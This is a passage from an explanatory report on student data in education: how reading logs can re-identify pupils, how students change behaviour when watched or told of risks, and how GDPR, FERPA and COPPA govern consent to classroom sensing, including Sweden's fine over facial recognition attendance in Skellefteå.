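The four minutes could come from social media. A pupil who posts "finally starting my maths reading" gives away one of them. Someone who collected enough such posts could find the pupil's code and everything else stored under it, possibly including final marks. Nobody at the school could tell that this had happened.

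Unicity can exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that the snooper knows the pupil is in the data and has exact times for her. It also varies with the data, and in much larger sets of records from two language-learning apps it stayed below 0.6 for one and 0.3 for the other. Replacing exact times with dates protected nearly everyone in the school data, even from someone who knew eight of the dates. But in a university class of 51, a few dates were still enough to single out several students, probably because they did not open the materials every day.

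These were ordinary reading logs, collected without a camera or wristband. A sensing system that deletes its video but keeps a label such as "distracted" for each minute would also store a list of times, which could presumably expose students in the same way.

### Nineteen students hear about the risk

Ito and colleagues then asked 19 undergraduates who used BookRoll in their own studies whether they would share their data with outside researchers, though no data was actually shared. They asked first about named records, again after explaining pseudonymisation, and a third time after explaining the risk of identification.

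Most students agreed to share even the named records, but five of them said they would then use the system differently. "I would keep the material open so I look studying it," one wrote. Another expected to take fewer notes and highlight less, to avoid revealing a lack of knowledge to others. The records they agreed to share would therefore have misrepresented how they studied.

After the explanation of pseudonymisation, nobody mentioned changing how they used the system, though answering that question was optional. The third explanation told them that someone could identify them from coded records, which none of the 19 had known, and five became less willing to share. Four who were still willing said they would change what they posted on social media.

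If a university tells students only that it has removed their names, it may get more data and more natural behaviour, but from students who misunderstand the risk. Some students will leave if it tells them everything.

Nineteen students are too few to show how many students would have second thoughts. Even in a random sample, five out of 19 would be compatible with anything from about a tenth to a half of all students having them. This sample was not random, since everyone in it attended one Japanese university. The students also answered three similar questions in a row, which may have encouraged them to change their minds. Ito and colleagues present the survey as a way of finding possible problems, and say they have not tested whether students would behave as they said they would.

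The last test asked how much it would matter if some students withdrew. Ito and colleagues had AI models write analyses like those an outside researcher might run, to predict how regular students' study habits were. They measured regularity with entropy, using the share of a student's time (p) that fell in each of four parts of the day:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Students score 0 if they always study in the same part of the day and 2 if they divide their time equally among all four parts. Each analysis examined whether a feature of students' records, such as how often they logged in, was associated with more or less regular habits. The researchers then estimated the smallest number of students whose withdrawal would reverse a result or change whether it was statistically significant. For a substantial share of the results, that number was less than 10% of the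 students, which in the school would be 75 pupils or fewer.

This is a worst case, because the method looks for the students whose absence would distort the results most. In the school data, it could find a small group whose removal changed both the direction and the significance of a result only 45% of the time, and in the university class it never could. Random withdrawals would usually distort the results much less, but students rarely withdraw at random, and a researcher cannot tell from the remaining data what the missing students would have shown.

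Ito and colleagues call the overall problem the third-party access effect. Because students know or suspect that outsiders will have the data, outsiders learn something different from it than they otherwise would.

### Worse data from wary learners

This is a practical problem for people who build sensing systems, as well as an ethical one. Suppose ten students in a class of 40 are lost, and a face-reading detector would normally find six of them. If half of the ten pretend to be confident, the detector finds about three. If five students who understand the lesson also pretend to be confused to get attention, the software sends eight alerts, and five of them are wrong. The teacher may even be worse off than before the camera was installed, because the confident faces fool her too.

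Accuracy figures from trials may be too optimistic for ordinary classrooms. The builders of the biology tutor Guru told pilot students only afterwards that the software had been responding to their attention. If a school is open about its system, students will know what triggers it, and they may act differently to protect their marks or a teacher's good opinion of them.

Students should be less likely to put on an act when they control the sensing, because they have little reason to fool software that reports only to them. The weakness is that some students will opt out. One participant in the British discussions suggested that students who were having difficulties might be the most likely to do so, and so miss the help meant for them. If they later changed their minds, a shared model trained on everyone else could work worst for them. In the University of Michigan School of Information's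 *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (2021), Florian Schaub, who worked on the Michigan study, would still give students the choice, but says that developers must adjust their models carefully.

Opponents of sensing can use the stories of acting and sabotage to support their claim that cameras damage learning, although the nursing students' experience suggests that some people stop noticing. But students also planned to change their behavior in response to an e-book system with no sensors, by leaving a book open or no longer highlighting what they did not understand. A school that removes its cameras and relies on reading logs may therefore still get a record of students trying to look studious, especially if they think someone outside the class will read it.

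## Can consent be free and informed in a school?

Tsai and colleagues found that students in Britain often agree to their university's data policy without reading it. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), a school that relies on consent must obtain a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes. A tick on an enrolment form may not meet that standard.

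### What counts as a yes

Consent is unambiguous if the learner does something to show it, such as signing a form. Silence does not count, so a European university that ran the Michigan experiment could not treat the 1,857 students who ignored the opt-out email as having agreed.

Specific consent covers a stated purpose. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR's preamble (GDPR.eu, *Recital 43 Freely given consent*), consent is presumed not to be free if a form lumps together uses that the organisation could have asked about separately. If the student stuck on one step of a mathematics problem ticked a single box covering both hints on her own screen and alerts to her teacher, her consent would probably be invalid, because she might want only the hints.

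Under Recital 42 of the GDPR, reprinted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7* page, a student's consent is informed only if she knows at least who is collecting the data and why. She must also be able to refuse or withdraw consent "without detriment". Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, and the request for consent must be clearly separate from other matters in the same document. Few enrolment packs would meet that last requirement.

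The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data only when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely. Article 9 forbids that use unless an exception, such as explicit consent, applies. Software can track a student's gaze to guess whether her mind is wandering without identifying her from her eyes, so ordinary consent might be enough. The law may therefore set stricter conditions for taking attendance by face recognition than for guessing what a student is thinking, at least where the separate EU ban on inferring emotions in education does not apply.

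Schools have most trouble meeting the requirement that consent be "freely given". Under Recital 43, consent is doubtful wherever one side clearly has more power, "in particular where the controller is a public authority" (the controller is whoever decides how to use the data). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, concludes that public authorities are unlikely to be able to rely on consent (guidelines reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2020). Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, say the imbalance is even greater when the person is a child.

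Families cannot easily escape the imbalance by leaving. Privacy International's *Consent in Schools* (2 December 2026) describes the obstacles. If there is another school nearby, the same authority often runs it with similar technology, or it charges fees or is religious. A child with a disability may also need support that other schools lack. Home schooling depends on the parents' skills, money and free time, and parents who simply keep a child at home may face prosecution. For most families, the only practical option is to refuse within the school, on whatever terms it offers.

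The campaign group also sets a high standard for being informed. It wants people to "genuinely fully understand" the consequences of saying yes or no, while Recital 42 requires only that they know who is collecting the data and why. Taken literally, the stricter standard would invalidate most consent to software, and probably to surgery too. But the legal minimum is too low for sensing, because a university could meet it without telling students that the software often misjudges them.

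### Twenty-two pupils in Skellefteå

The Swedish data protection authority applied these tests to a trial at an upper secondary school in Skellefteå (Datainspektionen, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679*, 2019). For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered a classroom, and software compared their faces with earlier pictures to record who was present. The municipal board responsible for the school estimated that a manual register took ten minutes per lesson and that face recognition would save the school 17,280 hours a year.

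The board had taken several precautions that designers of sensing systems recommend. It kept the pictures and names on an offline computer in a locked cabinet. Guardians gave explicit consent and could withdraw it at any time. The school recorded attendance the old way for any pupil who did not want to take part.

Datainspektionen nevertheless found the consent invalid, because it considered the relationship between the school and its pupils as well as the choice they were offered. Pupils depend on the school for their marks, student finance and education, and so for later study or work. Many are also children. The authority accepted that consent can sometimes work in schools, and cited a government inquiry's example of photographing pupils for a school catalogue. Attendance is different because the law requires the school to check it and the record matters a great deal to the pupil.

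The same reasoning suggests that consent to sensing becomes weaker the more the school uses the results to check on learners. A heads-up rate that counts towards marks, as students at Nanjing University feared, is close to the attendance register. A hint that only the pupil sees is closer to the school photograph in that respect, although the recording is far more intrusive. A teacher alert falls in between, because it can bring help but also means that the person who gives the marks learns of the problem.

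The authority also found that the board had failed to assess the risks properly or to consult the authority first. The GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects, so the school had to meet every requirement even during a three-week test. In its paperwork, the board had listed the guardians' agreement among its reasons for concluding that it needed no special risk assessment, a check meant to protect the families.

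The fine was 200,000 kronor, 2% of the 10 million maximum for a public body. *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019), an English summary from the authority, now called IMY, puts it at about €20,000. The sensitive data, the children's dependence on the school and the deliberate breach counted against the board, while the short trial and small number of pupils counted in its favour. Because the board planned to continue, the authority also warned it that doing so would probably break the law. A court of appeal in Stockholm upheld the decision and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). Digital Freedom Fund's *Protecting Children's Digital Rights in Schools* describes a second data protection authority that rejected consent to facial recognition in schools for the same reason.

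The decision protected the pupils' privacy by setting aside their families' choice. Nothing in it suggests that any family felt pressured, and a parent who had thought about the trial and liked it could fairly complain that the authority had overruled her. The authority's defenders can reply that such pressure is hard to detect, because families who feel it still consent.

### Who agrees on a child's behalf

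Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a child can consent alone to an online service from the age of 16, and each country may lower the age to as little as 13. Younger children need a parent's agreement. The rule covers services offered directly to a child, such as a language app that a 14-year-old finds for herself. It does not settle who should agree to software her school has bought. The Swedish inquiry thought either the guardian or the pupil might agree, depending on the pupil's age.

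In the United States, the school can often consent instead of the parent. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally bars schools that receive federal education money from releasing a pupil's records without a parent's written consent, but it makes an exception for "school officials". The Congressional Research Service's legal briefing for Congress, *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), explains that online educational services can count as officials. According to Creel and Dixit, the company must do work that school staff used to do, stay under the district's direct control and accept the same limits on reusing the data as staff. Most educational technology companies qualify. Parents cannot sue a school that breaks FERPA, though the Department of Education can withdraw its funding.

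FERPA covers only records that a school, or someone acting for it, "maintains". In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that the marks pupils give one another's papers are not education records before the teacher enters them in a gradebook. By analogy, FERPA might not cover an image of a pupil's face that software analyses and deletes a second later, but it probably would cover a stored label such as "frustrated".

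For children under 13, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information online. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance quoted in Taft's *Simplifying Classroom Consent* allows a school to consent as "the parent's agent". A company may presume that the school has the parents' agreement, so it can start collecting data even if nobody has asked the parents. K-12 Dive, a news site for school leaders, reports that a school can consent for parents only if the company uses the data solely for education and not commercially.

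The FTC proposed in 2024 to write this exception into its regulations, but left it out of the final version, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Companies have until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the rule's other changes. The FTC said that the Department of Education was planning to amend its FERPA regulations and that it did not want the two sets of rules to conflict. For now, the FTC will enforce COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. In *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, the nonprofit PIPC called this explanation "a flimsy excuse" that leaves schools and parents in uncertainty.

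In July 2026, Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) listed the department's rule changes for September. They concern what counts as an education record and what schools may disclose to vendors, the two points that matter most for sensing. A bill to rewrite COPPA passed the Senate in March 2026 but had not become law by the start of the school year, according to Safar's *Children's Online Privacy Looks Different This School Year, Even Without COPPA 2.0*.

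*USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) reports that the US Department of Education now believes schools need written parental consent before they ask pupils about any of eight protected subjects, including mental health problems, and that a chance to opt out is no longer enough. A school might therefore need a signature to ask a pupil whether she feels anxious, but it is much less clear that it would need one to let software guess from her face.

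### Doing without consent, and limits after a yes

European schools can often process data without consent, because the GDPR lists five other legal grounds. The most useful one for a state school is a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in law and be proportionate to its aim. In its draft guidelines, the Council of Europe prefers a basis in law to consent for routine processing.

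The Skellefteå board made this argument too. The authority agreed that Swedish law gives schools a reason to keep attendance records, but found no law that allowed them to do so with sensitive data such as face scans. A more serious intrusion needs a more precise law to support it. A university that wanted to sense its students' attention would probably have the same difficulty, since a general duty to teach well is a vague basis for tracking their eyes.

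The EDPB's *Camera surveillance during daytime is justified at Swedish school to prevent fires* (2023) reports that Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, accepted daytime cameras at a Stockholm school in 2023 as a way to prevent fires. People had complained that the school had not told pupils and guardians about the cameras. IMY still fined the city's education board and ordered it to publish the correct legal basis and explain people's rights within four weeks of the decision becoming final.

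A student loses some control when her university stops relying on consent, because she can no longer withdraw it. She can still object, but the university may override her objection if it has compelling reasons. In return, the university has to justify the system on its merits instead of relying on her agreement.

Schools must justify collecting data even when families consent. The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and Recital 39 allows processing only if other methods could not reasonably achieve that purpose. Schools can take attendance without scanning faces, so the Skellefteå trial would have been unlawful even if the authority had accepted the families' consent.

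Whether a camera seems necessary depends on how a school words its purpose. If the purpose is to help students who are stuck, activity data may be enough, since no trial has yet shown that gaze data works better. If the purpose is to detect wandering attention during a lecture, clicks are almost useless and a camera looks necessary. Because the school writes the purpose, a regulator would have to ask whether it had chosen a narrow one to fit the equipment. It would help to require a purpose that learners would recognise as their own, such as understanding the lecture.

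### Why schools have a reason to say little

A university that needs students' agreement is more likely to get it if they know less about the sensing and its risks. In Han and colleagues' study, students rated help far lower once they heard about the sensing. In Ito and colleagues' study, some students became less willing to share their records once they understood the risk.

The effect is not universal, since Sepp's detailed statements about ordinary data collection did not make students less accepting. Openness probably reduces acceptance most when the facts would surprise people, as a camera that judges emotions would. Those are also the facts students most need to know. An institution can leave them out without lying, for example by saying only that it "uses data to support your learning".

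Even an honest school may not be able to tell students what will happen to their data. Fewer than a quarter of agreements between American schools and vendors state the purpose for which data will be disclosed, according to Tech Policy Press' *The case for making edtech companies liable under FERPA*. In a survey cited by Creel and Dixit, 55% of parents had received any disclosure about data collection. New America's *Empowering Student Agency in the Digital Age* found that students and teachers were confused about their schools' privacy policies. Students said the policies were often buried in long codes of conduct that people signed without fully understanding.

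The table lists the information a useful notice would give the student with the mathematics problem. The sample wording assumes gaze software that is correct about as often as the detector in the biology tutor Guru. The last column shows what studies have found on each point.

| What she needs to know | Sample wording | What studies found |
|---|---|---|
| What the software records | "Your webcam will track your eyes during this task." | Only two of 20 Monash students mentioned that cameras had filmed them |
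| What it infers, and how often it is wrong | "It guesses whether your mind is wandering. About two alerts in three are wrong." | Han and colleagues' students cared more about risks and flaws than about how the algorithm worked |
| Who sees the result | "Only you, unless you choose to tell your teacher." | None of Tsai and colleagues' 26 students could recall any details of what they had agreed to |
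| Whether others could trace it to her | "Someone who knows when you studied might find your record." | None of Ito and colleagues' 19 students had known this about coded records |
| How long it lasts | "We delete it at the end of the course." | In a 2016 study cited by Creel and Dixit, 78 of 118 school services and apps kept data after students had graduated |
| What happens if she refuses | "You will get the same hints, based on your time on each step." | In the survey cited by Creel and Dixit, 32% of parents said they could not opt out |

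The notice is short enough to read before a task, so its length doesn't justify leaving anything out. The main obstacle is the second row, because neither the company selling the software nor a university that has paid for it has much wish to bring up its error rate. If most students refused the camera after reading the error rate, any earlier agreement would have depended on their not knowing it.

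The last row determines whether students lose anything by refusing. In Skellefteå, pupils who declined lost nothing visible because the school took the register by hand. Students would lose more by refusing if hints depended on the webcam. The European Commission explains that people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without being at a disadvantage, but whether missing an optional extra is a disadvantage is debatable. A university could avoid the argument by giving everyone hints based on activity data and offering gaze tracking as an addition.

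### Adults with their own laptops

Much of this looks different for a university student who installs the software on her own computer and is the only one who sees what it infers. She is old enough to decide for herself, and FERPA gives students in higher education the rights that parents hold for schoolchildren. She can delete the program whenever she likes. The GDPR does not apply to a person's use of data in a "purely personal or household activity", although a company that received her data would still have to comply. If the data never left her computer, nobody else would have it, so nobody would need her consent.

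This answers the worry about freedom fairly well because the results are private, not because of her age. The Swedish authority mentioned childhood as an additional factor, but its main point, that pupils depend on the school for marks, student finance and future study, applies equally to a 20-year-old. An adult is in nearly the same position as the Skellefteå pupils if her lecturer receives the alerts, and much freer if the lecturer cannot tell who uses the software.

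Being older does little to ease the worry that students are poorly informed when they consent. The poorly informed students in the table were all in higher education. An adult on her own laptop needs the same notice as everybody else, including the sentence about wrong alerts.

"Own device" also assumes that the student has one. Creel and Dixit report that American schools monitor low-income students disproportionately because those students more often work on school-lent laptops, and staff can sometimes see their browsing live. A university student with a borrowed laptop could not be sure who controlled its software.

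A university that offered sensing on these terms should expect few users. Only about 5% of the Michigan students who received the opt-in email agreed, and they were not being asked to accept a camera. A few users are enough if the aim is to help those who want it, but they may not justify the price of the software, and the university could then start sending reminders or ask lecturers to recommend it in class. Under the EDPB's guidelines, any inappropriate pressure invalidates consent, and students may find it hard to ignore a recommendation from the person who marks their exam.
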